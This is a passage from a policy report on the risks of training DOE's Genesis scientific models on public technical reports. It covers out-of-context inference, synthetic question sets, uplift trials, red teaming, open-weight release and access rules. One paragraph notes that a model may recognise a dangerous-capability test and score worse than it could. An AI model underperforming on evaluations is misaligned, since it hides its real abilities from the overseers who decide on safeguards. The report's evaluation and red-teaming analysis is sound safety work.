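The experiments made inference easier by supplying about 5,000 consistent clues, all in much the same form, for each of the five places. A fact that follows from two old reports among a hundred thousand would be much harder to infer. The models also struggled with more complex rules, and their results varied considerably with the wording of the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make inferences of this kind where it mattered for safety. That conclusion is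 now more than two years old and was based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It may not hold for current models, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) examined a problem closer to association. Suppose a model learns from one document that Joe Biden was born in 1942 and from another that Stephen Hawking was born in the same year as Biden. If no document states Hawking's birth year, the model has to combine the two facts to give it. The paper found that models had limited ability to do this, although they could easily make the same deduction when both facts were in the prompt. A model of that generation might therefore have had facts A and B from two reports in its weights and still failed to produce statement S, while a user who pasted both reports into the prompt would have got S at once.

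Later work found more of this ability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about later examples. It also cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models could describe the behavior their training examples taught. None of these results shows how often a model would connect two particular facts that each appeared once.

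Current models can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ferdinan and colleagues report that such models do substantially better than older ones on graduate-level science questions, among other tasks.

This supports the argument that RL on DOE's reports would add little risk, since a general model without special training may be able to combine public reports that a user gives it. But the user still has to know which reports to supply.

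RL may help a model find related facts on its own. Zhang and colleagues gave models pairs of entries from a classification system, such as two patent categories, and asked them to trace each one up to the nearest category that contained both. Models trained to reason did better than ordinary ones, and their lead grew as the paths became longer. The study compared published models whose training may have differed in several ways, so RL may not explain the whole difference. It also used an orderly hierarchy, and the connections between technical reports are not organized that way.

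None of these studies ran the experiment most relevant to the central question, which would train a model by RL on questions that link two documents and then test whether it had become better at linking other documents. They show that RL can improve recall beyond the training questions and that models can sometimes infer unstated facts. These findings make it reasonable to guess, but do not establish, that practice in combining reports carries over to new reports.

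### Whether a question set resembles a compilation

A question set made from public reports might count as a compilation under DOE's classification rules if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. The argument for this is that writing the questions involves selecting the information worth knowing and connecting information scattered across the reports. No experiment has tested this argument as a whole, and the published methods support some parts of it better than others.

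These projects all selected their material. Cen and colleagues discarded uninformative documents. Liu and colleagues had other models attempt each question and dropped those that most of the models marked as unanswerable. In *Graduate-Level Science Reasoning Data with NeMo Data Designer*, Corneil and Tramel of the chip company NVIDIA describe narrowing a huge collection of web text to about 14 million mostly academic documents that were technically correct and required advanced reasoning. They then rotated among detailed subject codes so that no field would dominate. The resulting selection of difficult science covered many fields fairly evenly, which is close to what "completeness" suggests.

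The range of usable documents is also growing. *Golden Goose* (2026) describes a way to turn internet text that contains reasoning but no checkable answer into RL tasks. A report without a neat numerical result could therefore still be used in a question set.

The answers can also go beyond the documents. Corneil and Tramel told a model to write a question that was inspired by a passage and required more than recall. A model then answered the question without seeing the passage. Its answer might appear in no source, and it might be wrong, because nobody compared it with the text. NVIDIA used these questions and answers in pretraining instead of RL. When the questions and answers replaced 8% of the training text for an 8-billion-parameter model, its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning rose from 43.4 to 45.8. In *Webscale-RL*, by contrast, a checker required the source document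 to support every answer, so that question set should contain far fewer new conclusions.

The claim that question-writing links scattered facts has much less support. Cen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues wrote each question from a single document, and Corneil and Tramel used a single passage of fewer than 4,096 characters. The system built by Guo and colleagues could draw on several retrieved passages, but their results do not show how many questions needed more than one. The footbridge question requires two separate reports, which goes beyond what most of these systems were designed to write. A question set made from reports does not necessarily connect scattered facts, but the concern about association would apply directly if a developer chose to write questions that do.

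Question sets also leave out much of what the reports contain. Three multiple-choice questions cannot replace a scientific paper, and a short answer usually omits the method behind it. For most purposes, a person learning a subject would do better to read the reports. This weakens the comparison with a compilation, which is valuable because it puts so much useful material in one place.

It would help to measure what share of the answers in a question set appear in none of its source documents, and whether a person with the question set learns more than a person with the documents and a search engine. None of these studies reports either result. Researchers could start with harmless subjects, since Cen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and NVIDIA have put their question sets online.

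That habit of publishing matters for screening. If developers published questions and answers made from DOE's reports, anyone could read a sensitive conclusion in the answer key without running the model.

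## Testing the trained model for uplift

Reviewers can't read a model's weights the way they read a question set, so someone has to test what the model can do before its developer publishes it. Question benchmarks cost the least, expert probing costs more, and controlled trials that compare people with and without a model cost the most.

### What to compare the model with

Trials usually measure uplift by comparing a model's help with a person's other sources, such as a search engine. For a model trained on government reports, this comparison would overstate the reports' effect, because it would also include the effect of the large amount of science that a trillion-parameter model learns from the web.

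To find out what the reports added, testers need the same model from before and after training on them. The success rate with other sources is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when they subtract one uplift from the other:

uplift added by the corpus = (success rate with the model after training) − (success rate with the same model before training)

Both versions should have the same tools, including a search engine that can reach OSTI.GOV, because a real user would have them. More training of any kind may improve a model a little, so a careful tester would also train a copy of the earlier version on the same amount of unrelated material.

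| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The finished model against the internet | Everything the model offers, including what it learned elsewhere |
| The finished model against a rival that anyone can download | What releasing it adds to the models people already have |
| The finished model against itself before training on the reports | What the reports and the questions made from them added |
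| The model after RL on the questions against the model after pretraining on the same reports | What the questions added |

Comparing the model before and after RL would come closest to showing whether question sets create a risk of their own. Deciding about release also requires the other comparisons, because the reports might add little to a model that was already dangerous.

### Question benchmarks

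A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Software can put thousands of questions to both versions of a model and repeat the test after each stage of training, which makes even small changes easy to detect. A benchmark would also suit the missing experiment on whether practice in linking some reports helps a model link others. A developer would leave some reports out of the practice questions and write test questions that each require two of the omitted reports.

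*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, compared with about 22% for human experts. These scores show that the models have extensive knowledge of virology, but the test doesn't measure whether a beginner would know what to ask or could act on the answers.

Some newer benchmarks have the model do a job instead of answering a question. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that require both biology and programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on them. In a real laboratory, one OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot that joined pieces of DNA. This is better evidence of practical ability than a quiz score, although people still had to provide the robot and the laboratory.

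Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may recognize a test of dangerous abilities and do worse than it could. This was one possible explanation when one Claude model scored below its predecessor. A tester comparing two versions would have to check that the later one had not simply become better at recognizing tests.

### Probing by experts

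In expert probing, often called red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get useful help from a model and then judge the results. They can ask follow-up questions when an answer is vague, or notice that a plan fails at a step no benchmark covers. They can also recognize a correct answer that is missing from an answer key, which matters for a model that might reach conclusions no report contains.

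Experts know what to ask next, so they may lead a model to an answer that a novice would never reach. Experts are also scarce, and their grades for the model's answers are partly a matter of opinion. To compare a model before and after training, testers could show each expert answers from both versions without revealing which was which. This would stop experts from giving higher grades to the version they expected to be more dangerous.

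Companies find it especially hard to test a model on nuclear weapons because the people who could recognize a dangerous answer may not tell them what one looks like. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA, DOE's weapons agency, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment.

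After a year of this testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "risk indicators" that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff build their classifier from it. In Anthropic's tests on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. In real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

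These figures describe a filter on conversations, not how much the models knew about weapons. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have published the red-teaming findings. Publishing them in detail could confirm which answers were right, so outsiders have to take the result on trust. The classifier would also do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because the developer never sees the conversations.

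NNSA could still help test a model trained on DOE's reports. In a secure environment, its assessors could put classified questions to the versions from before and after that training, then tell the developer only whether the later version did noticeably better. If it did, the developer would know there was a problem but not which answers had caused it, so it might have to drop whole subjects from the collection and train the model again. NNSA is part of DOE, which sponsors the model. This makes such a test easier to arrange but also means that DOE would be checking its own product.

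### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial measures uplift directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public one in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices and network.

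For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday. Their five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in. The preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

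| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |

The trial found no significant difference on the main measure, but the interval is wide enough to include the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. A P of 0.059 means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favor about 6% of the time. Testing several tasks and groups also makes it more likely that at least one low P will occur by chance, so the cell culture results are suggestive at most.

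Other measures also suggested a benefit. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis planned only after the trial, which estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models probably provided a modest benefit, but they may have provided none.

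The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models are also more than a year old. Participants mainly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the study's last weeks. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held participants back in one of the core tasks. Newer models are much stronger at this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model led most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including those for analyzing biological data and designing proteins. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate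 of the worst case.

The difficulty of learning manual skills from text may change more slowly. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, so some of them probably missed help that was already available.

### Studies on computers and paper

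Earlier trials, in which people planned on paper, also found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. An exercise by the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a model.

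*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect using models from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Its 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems that needed only a computer, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the benchmarks without AI, and the novices with models beat them on three.

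That study has weaknesses too. Ten people without science backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Some participants had experience testing language models, and a few found questions from two of the benchmarks online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, but they make the exact figure less reliable.

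The two results are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of work. A model can do a calculation for a novice, but it cannot do the physical work in a laboratory. DOE's reports cover subjects that involve each kind of work. The computer study is the better guide to what a trained model might add in fields where the main obstacle is finding and combining published results, while the laboratory trial is more relevant where the obstacle is equipment, materials or hands-on skill.

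Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help. The novices ignored good answers or asked poor questions. A trial with volunteers therefore does not set an upper limit on uplift, because a less confident user who copied the model's answer might do better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may also gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

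### A trial that misses a real effect

Suppose a developer trains a model on reports about bridge maintenance and wants to know whether it has become more useful to beginners. The model answers 192 of 400 new questions correctly (48%) before this training and 240 (60%) after it. The 95% interval for the 12-point gain runs from about 5 to 19 points, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

The developer then recruits 80 beginners and asks each to repair and repaint a rusty test panel. Half use the earlier version and half use the later one. Suppose the later version doubles the true success rate, from 10% to 20%. A typical result would be 4 successes out of 40 with the earlier version and 8 out of 40 with the later one. The 95% interval for this 10-point difference runs from −5.5 to 25.5 points, so the developer would have to report no significant difference.

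A trial of this size would detect the doubling only about one time in four. To detect it four times in five, the developer would need about 400 people. The benchmark has enough questions to detect a change, but only the trial measures what beginners can do, and it has too few people to do so reliably. A developer who reported only the trial could truthfully write that it found no significant uplift, and most readers would wrongly conclude that the model does not help beginners.

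Reflection AI, one of DOE's open-weight partners, ran a trial before releasing its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how novices planned a biological threat with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, without knowing which. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift," but acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier.

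That conclusion is too strong. A small trial with an outlier can easily miss a real effect, and a comparison between two models cannot show how much either one helps someone who already has the internet. The comparison does address whether releasing Beam would give people much that they could not already get from Kimi K3, which is useful to know. Reflection has also begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

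### How Anthropic sets thresholds

AI companies use such tests to decide how much protection a model needs. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic adds protections without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. It later explained that it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with a basic scientific education. This is sensible because trials are often inconclusive.

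In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty."

Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Participants had 16 hours to complete a project with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants believed they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept making subtle errors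 of judgment, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

Graders and participants estimated the time savings, and no comparison group did the same project without the model, so these figures are weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled trial would be. They suggest that the model's help is growing quickly, but the feasibility scores suggest that it still isn't enough to replace an expert.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents regularly, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time the company decides the improvement is not enough. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he doubts that this method would catch the change in advance.

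This is a serious objection, because the case against CB-2 rests largely on the errors the models still make. A new tool or a better way of checking the model's work could remove several of those errors at once, without any change in the weights. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as evidence improves, but it is harder to accuse of adjusting the test afterward if it writes down beforehand which result would decide the question.

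For DOE, a threshold on the whole model could also hide the effect of the reports. A model might have reached CB-1 before training on any of them, or it might gain a great deal from them and still fall short of CB-2. Comparing the model before and after training would detect the change in either case.

### What changes when the weights are open

Anthropic can respond to a worrying test result by controlling access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply for Mythos. If testers discover a new danger after release, Anthropic can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, neither of which is possible for a developer that has published its weights.

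Users can also retrain the released model and connect it to tools that did not exist during testing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software for planning and calling tools can make a system more capable than the model alone. Testing only the released version would therefore understate what people could eventually do with it.

To partly account for changes users might make, testers can remove the model's refusals, connect good tools and train both versions further on the subject of concern. OpenAI did much the same when it estimated the worst-case risks of its own open-weight model. If the version trained without the reports catches up after a little extra training, the reports have added less than the first comparison suggested, because a user could easily have added the same ability. If the gap remains, the reports have added an ability that is harder to reproduce.

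Even this covers only the training methods and tools available at the time. A developer planning an open release should therefore want results well below a worrying level, leaving a margin for improvements in those methods and tools over the years people will use the weights. Nobody can reliably calculate that margin. A hosted model needs a smaller margin because its developer can test it again later and act on the result.

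### DOE's plans for testing Genesis models

The Department of Energy (DOE) has published general plans for evaluating the Genesis Mission's models. In *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, DOE promises open tools and benchmarks for robustness, scientific validity, safety and performance on new problems. DOE's *ModCon*, a set of slides from May 2026, names Stefan Wild of Berkeley Lab as head of evaluation and Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory as head of AI security and safety. It also describes a leaderboard that ranks AI models.

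Neither document mentions testing for uplift or misuse, or comparing a model before and after training on DOE's material. Both predate the announcement of Genesis-Science-1, and DOE may have unpublished plans. But a general promise to test "safety" could mean checking whether an agent damages laboratory equipment, which would not measure what a stranger could do with the weights.

Open benchmarks suit most of this work because other scientists can check them. They would be a poor choice for sensitive subjects, since a public list of questions would show people which topics to look into, and developers might train on the questions. DOE would need a second, private set for those subjects, with NNSA's help on nuclear questions. Every gain in ability also counts as an improvement on the leaderboard. If a model's score in one field jumped after training on the reports, the evaluation team would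 presumably be pleased, but the safety team would need to know before release.

The cheapest useful step is for Arcee to save a copy of Genesis-Science-1 before training it on DOE's material, and another before any RL on questions made from that material. Storing the copies costs very little compared with training the model. Without them, anyone who later wanted to test what the reports had added would have to pay to repeat much of the training.

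## Deciding what to include, restrict or withhold

After the checks and tests, many reports will look harmless and a few will need to go to classification officials. Some will fall in between, and someone has to decide whether to train on them and who may use the resulting model.

### Five choices

| Choice | What it guards against | What it costs science | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every public report | Nothing beyond what the original release reviews caught | Nothing | Any mistake in those reviews goes into the model |
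| Leave some reports out | A model that knows those reports without looking them up | Weaker knowledge of the fields they come from | A user gives the model the reports, or copies enter with web text |
| Train a separate, controlled-access model on a subset | Use by people nobody has vetted | Delays for approval and the price of a second model | An approved user passes on the answers |
| Withhold the question set | People reading conclusions in the answer key | Other scientists cannot check or reuse the questions | Someone writes similar questions from the same reports |
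| Withhold the weights | Private misuse and retraining | Researchers depend on the developer for access | Someone steals the weights or trains a similar model |

The reports stay public under all five choices, so DOE's restrictions can add time and effort but cannot make anything secret again. Restrictions are more useful when the work is hard to repeat, such as training a trillion-parameter model, than when it is fairly cheap, such as writing a question set. But instead of training a new model from scratch, someone could train an existing open-weight model further on the reports.

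A developer can withhold the question set by training on it but keeping it private, or by leaving it out of training. If the developer trains on a question and publishes the weights, people may be able to get the answer from the model even though they can't read the answer key. A developer that is worried about a particular answer should therefore leave that question out of training.

DOE can also publish a question set or a model later, but it cannot take one back after publishing it. This is a good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear and a useful test is only a few weeks away. It is a weaker reason to wait for years, because a scientific model could be out of date by the time anyone received it.

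### The guidelines on geospatial data

US agencies faced a similar decision after September 11, 2001, when they worried that terrorists could use public maps and other geospatial data, which describe where things are. Some organizations cut off access without assessing the danger or what the public would lose. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) gave them a common procedure. It asks three main questions:

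1. Would the data help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
2. Is the information difficult to observe and unavailable from open sources?
3. Do the security costs of releasing the data outweigh the benefits to society?

An organization may restrict the data only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Even then, it should first consider changing the data, for example by removing a detail or making it less precise, and then ask the same questions about the new version. The guidelines forbid adding false information. If changing the data doesn't work, the organization can limit who may see, use or redistribute it. The guidelines favor the lightest restriction that would work.

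The procedure also involves checking whether the organization has the legal authority to change or restrict the data. If it doesn't, and nobody with that authority agrees to act, the data stays open even if all three answers were yes.

An organization that received the data from someone else should not run the test. It should follow the originator's instructions, and if there are none, it may presume that no restrictions apply. This is sensible for a single map, since the people who made it probably know it best. But a company that received a hundred thousand unmarked reports could follow the rule and never consider what the reports reveal together.

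The Federal Geographic Data Committee advises anyone who makes a "derived" dataset, by combining or querying other datasets, to put it through the test and to consult the originators of any sensitive sources. A set of synthetic questions fits this description well. Its developer would be the originator and would have to answer the three questions about the answer key, even if every source report was public.

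The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025), a guide for airports, still presents the committee's decision tree as a model an airport could adopt.

### RAND's counts

A 2004 RAND study for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, with the US Geological Survey as a partner, had proposed much the same three questions. The committee considered RAND's analysis when it wrote the guidelines, but based its decision procedure on earlier work by the National States Geographic Information Council. RAND's researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs and offices that published geospatial information, 55 of them at DOE. They then picked 629 datasets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive details about important sites.

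| Result | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant to an attacker at first glance | 493 | 78% |
| Potentially useful, according to experts on attacks | 36 | 5.7% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |

RAND's mapping experts made the first estimate before speaking to their colleagues who studied attackers. They flagged nearly 14 times as many datasets as those colleagues later rated as potentially useful to an attacker. A developer that screens reports without knowing what would help an adversary could easily flag too many as well.

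RAND ruled out most of the remaining datasets with the second question. It looked at over 300 sources outside the federal government and often found the same information or better. In one case study, the location of an offshore oil platform was on a federal website, a county map and a commercial nautical chart, because boat crews need to know where the platform is to avoid hitting it.

Agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected 39 of the datasets RAND identified, including all four in the last row. RAND rated the other 35 as slightly significant at most. By that measure, the agencies had restricted every dataset that mattered, but only about 10% of the datasets they restricted mattered. However, the ratings were rough, and passwords kept the researchers from opening two of the four datasets that worried them most.

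These results should make people cautious about withdrawing public information hastily, but they are a poor guide to how many of OSTI's reports are sensitive. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) explain in a summary of the study, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, that attackers would probably find the details they needed elsewhere, including in textbooks and trade journals. Technical reports are more like those sources than like the maps that RAND cleared.

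The study also left out new information that someone might create by combining sources, which is the main concern with a training set. RAND acknowledged that pieces of information might be more useful to an attacker together than separately. Of the 70 datasets it rated as having low or medium significance, about 40% were tools that let users compare sites or combine different kinds of information. This suggests that combination deserves attention, although most of these tools only did what a person could do with some simple analysis of other sources.

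### An example with cherry trees

Suppose a town has published 300 reports, each giving the location and variety of one public cherry tree, and 40 more on when each variety ripens in different soils. The town wants to train a model on all 340. The adversary is a man who hopes to strip the fruit from the best trees before the town's annual picking day.

Every report would help him a little, so the answer to the first question is yes. But he can see the trees from the footpath and look up ripening dates in a gardening book, so the answer to the second question is no, and the town has no reason to restrict any of the reports. It has no reason to restrict the whole collection either, since he could download all 340 reports himself.

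A question-writing model then combines the reports and writes a question about which tree will ripen first this year. The answer key gives tree 214, on June 3. No report contains that answer, so the town has to ask the second question again. When RAND rated how unique a dataset was, it considered how easily someone could re-create it, and the town can do the same by giving the reports to a model that is already public. Withholding the answer would achieve little if that model names tree 214 nine times out of ten, but the answer is meaningfully new if the model almost never does.

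The third question is then easy, because the worst outcome is a few stolen buckets of cherries, while gardeners would benefit from better forecasts. If the town were still worried, it could change the answer to "early June" and leave out the tree's number. The town would also need to ask all three questions about the finished model, which might be able to predict ripening dates for trees its training questions didn't cover.

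As the example shows, the second question almost always has the same answer for a report that is already public, so a reviewer who applied the guidelines only to reports would clear nearly all of them. That is usually right when deciding whether people may read a report. Leaving a report out of a training set is a milder step, since the public can still read it, so weaker evidence may justify it. But a reviewer will learn more by asking the three questions about the answer key and the model than about the report.

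### Where a combined check would fit in the Genesis process

The Department of Energy (DOE) has its own procedure for selecting material that outsiders offer for the Genesis open models. It runs the procedure with input from universities, national laboratories and industry, and applications go through five gates.

| Gate | What it appears to decide |
|---|---|
| Scientific fit | Whether the material would help a model do useful science |
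| Rights and handling | Whether DOE and its partners may use it, and on what terms |
| Expert and evaluation readiness | Whether experts are available to support it and test the results |
| Technical integration | Whether the developers can fit it into training |
| Final program selection | Whether to accept it |

DOE has published only the names of the gates, so the right-hand column is an inference from those names and the application instructions. The second gate is the natural place to check whether a contribution is sensitive by itself. Contributors specify how others may handle their material, and they should know if it came with restrictions. But they don't know what everyone else is contributing, and none of the five gate names suggests a check on the combined material.

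That check would be hard to do at any of the five gates because applicants send only descriptions and metadata. A description of a dataset on paint might omit the one measurement that matters when someone combines the paint data with a dataset on bridges. Reviewers would have to do the check after the selected contributors deliver their files and before training starts. At the second gate, DOE could still ask applicants which other kinds of data would make theirs more sensitive, so the later reviewers would know where to look first.

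DOE would also have to repeat the check, because it expects new deadlines about every three months. If it accepted 20 contributions in the first round, reviewers would have 190 pairs to compare. Another 20 in the second round would add 590 pairs. This is manageable if reviewers first compare contributions by subject and read closely only where two of them seem to fit together.

Reinforcement-learning tasks need a separate check because they come with answers already written. A contributor could have based them on OSTI's reports or any other source. DOE should ask for the source documents for each task, and reviewers should apply the three questions to the answers. These checks would take longer than the original schedule allowed, since the first round left less than three weeks between the application deadline for these tasks and their delivery.

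### Who should have access to models trained on DOE data

In its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (November 2025), the Department of Energy (DOE) asked companies and researchers how it should build AI models from its scientific data. Its questions included how to "anonymize and desensitize data" and how to govern shared data and models. DOE also suggested, as an example, requiring partners to deploy new models first in the United States and share them with allies. Eight months later it announced Genesis-Science-1, whose weights anyone in the world will be able to download.

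According to the Department of Energy's official notice, the law behind the request requires DOE to provide the models "to the scientific community" through government, academic and private programs, including cloud services. That wording does not appear to require DOE to publish the models' weights, so it could probably comply either by publishing them or by giving scientists controlled access.

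Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts more than two million AI models, wants DOE to publish datasets, models and benchmarks by default, with "tiered, risk-based exceptions." It made the recommendation in response to a separate DOE request about training scientists. It argues that open release keeps institutions from paying for the same work twice and lets smaller ones take part. It also wants to reverse a decline in transparency. In its analysis of more than 850,000 models, the share that disclosed their training data fell from nearly 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. It accepts delayed or conditional release for security reasons, but it does not define the tiers or say who would decide what belongs in each.

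The Foundation for American Innovation's *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* takes nearly the opposite view. The think tank wants export controls on access to models trained on DOE data so that American companies keep their "competitive advantages." American companies would get the data first, and their access would depend partly on how much they manufacture and how many people they employ in the United States. Close allies could share computing power later. For sensitive data, including nuclear data, the think tank recommends secure computing environments and encryption that lets a model train on data nobody can read. Encryption would stop a partner's staff from copying the data, but the model would still learn from it, so DOE would need to control who could use the model.

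The Institute for Progress, another think tank, is more concerned that DOE pursue fewer of the Genesis Mission's 26 challenges. It lists digitizing eight decades of nuclear records as one of those challenges but doesn't argue for or against it. Some of its advice would favor that project, because it wants DOE to concentrate on work where the government adds something unique, such as classified research, and it considers scientific datasets one of DOE's clear strengths. It counts open weights among the possible reasons for DOE to build a new model, but it also suggests systems that give different users different subsets of data or models to protect intellectual property.

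Biosecurity researchers such as Bloomfield and colleagues want graded access based on what a model could learn from the data, with most biological data left open.

These groups were not responding to one another, but their arguments conflict. Hugging Face could object that the Foundation for American Innovation's controls would shut out small institutions and researchers abroad, while foreign developers trained their own models on the same public reports. The foundation could reply that cleaning and organizing the reports is expensive, and that publishing the results would give competitors work that American taxpayers had paid for. That is a fair point about money, but it has little to do with misuse, since the foundation's tests could admit a dangerous person at an American company and exclude a harmless university in Brazil.

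Graded access for biosecurity would sort users by their purpose and safeguards, which is a better way to prevent harm. Its supporters could also point out that Hugging Face's exceptions will not work unless someone defines them before release. Hugging Face could answer that committees are often slow and cautious, and that an open default forces them to justify each restriction. Both sides would keep most data open and restrict some of it. They disagree mainly about who has to prove their case when the risk is uncertain.

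The decision should depend on whether the material is already public. For OSTI's reports, Hugging Face's default is a sensible starting point, because keeping them out of a model protects fairly little. Nobody can download nuclear records that exist only on paper or film, so controlling access to the digital versions would work, and whoever wants to publish them should have to show that it is safe. New question sets also start out private, but in most subjects a quick check should be enough to clear them.

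The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends keeping specialized scientific models separate and letting a general model query them through a software interface. It recommends this for flexibility and cost, but the same design could help with the material in between. DOE could train an open-weight model on ordinary reports and keep a small, restricted model for sensitive ones. Approved scientists could use both together, and DOE could change the restricted model or switch it off if it later found a problem with it.

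### Who can see enough to decide

| Who | What they can see | What they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory that wrote a report | The report and usually its release file | The rest of the collection |
| OSTI | The reports and their access limits | The question set and the weights |
| DOE's Office of Classification | The classification guides | The training data, unless someone sends it |
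| Arcee | The training data, the questions and the model | The classification guides |
| Scientists who will use the model | What the material is good for | Most of the security concerns |

No one in this table has enough information to decide alone. DOE is in the best position to bring them together because it has the guides and the secure computers and is already working with Arcee. But DOE also has a conflict of interest. Darío Gil, its under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, is trying to double the productivity of American science within a decade. He has good reasons to want a release on time, so a different senior official should approve the security decision.

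Security specialists should not decide alone either, and at least one person who would use the reports or the model should take part. The Federal Geographic Data Committee warns that security specialists may overestimate the danger of releasing data and are unlikely to know how much of the information is available elsewhere. The benefits of release are also easy to miss because they are spread among many people outside the organization.

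The Department of Energy (DOE) needs no special power to leave a report out of its own training set. To stop a company from training on the same report, it would need a law such as the Atomic Energy Act. The Genesis Mission executive order isn't enough, because an order of this kind cannot create new legal authority, according to LawAI, a group that studies law and AI. DOE also can't treat the whole mission as exempt research under its generative AI policy. The policy exempts most basic and applied research, but not research meant to develop applications for national use, and it gives the Genesis Mission as an example of research that isn't exempt.

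Sharing restricted material with a partner can also make it harder to withhold from others. The Federal Geographic Data Committee warns organizations to make sure that giving data to a few selected recipients does not let others demand it under freedom-of-information laws. If DOE wanted to keep an unclassified question set private, it would need a legal ground for refusing such a request, which its lawyers should identify before anyone writes the questions.

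### Records and exclusion lists

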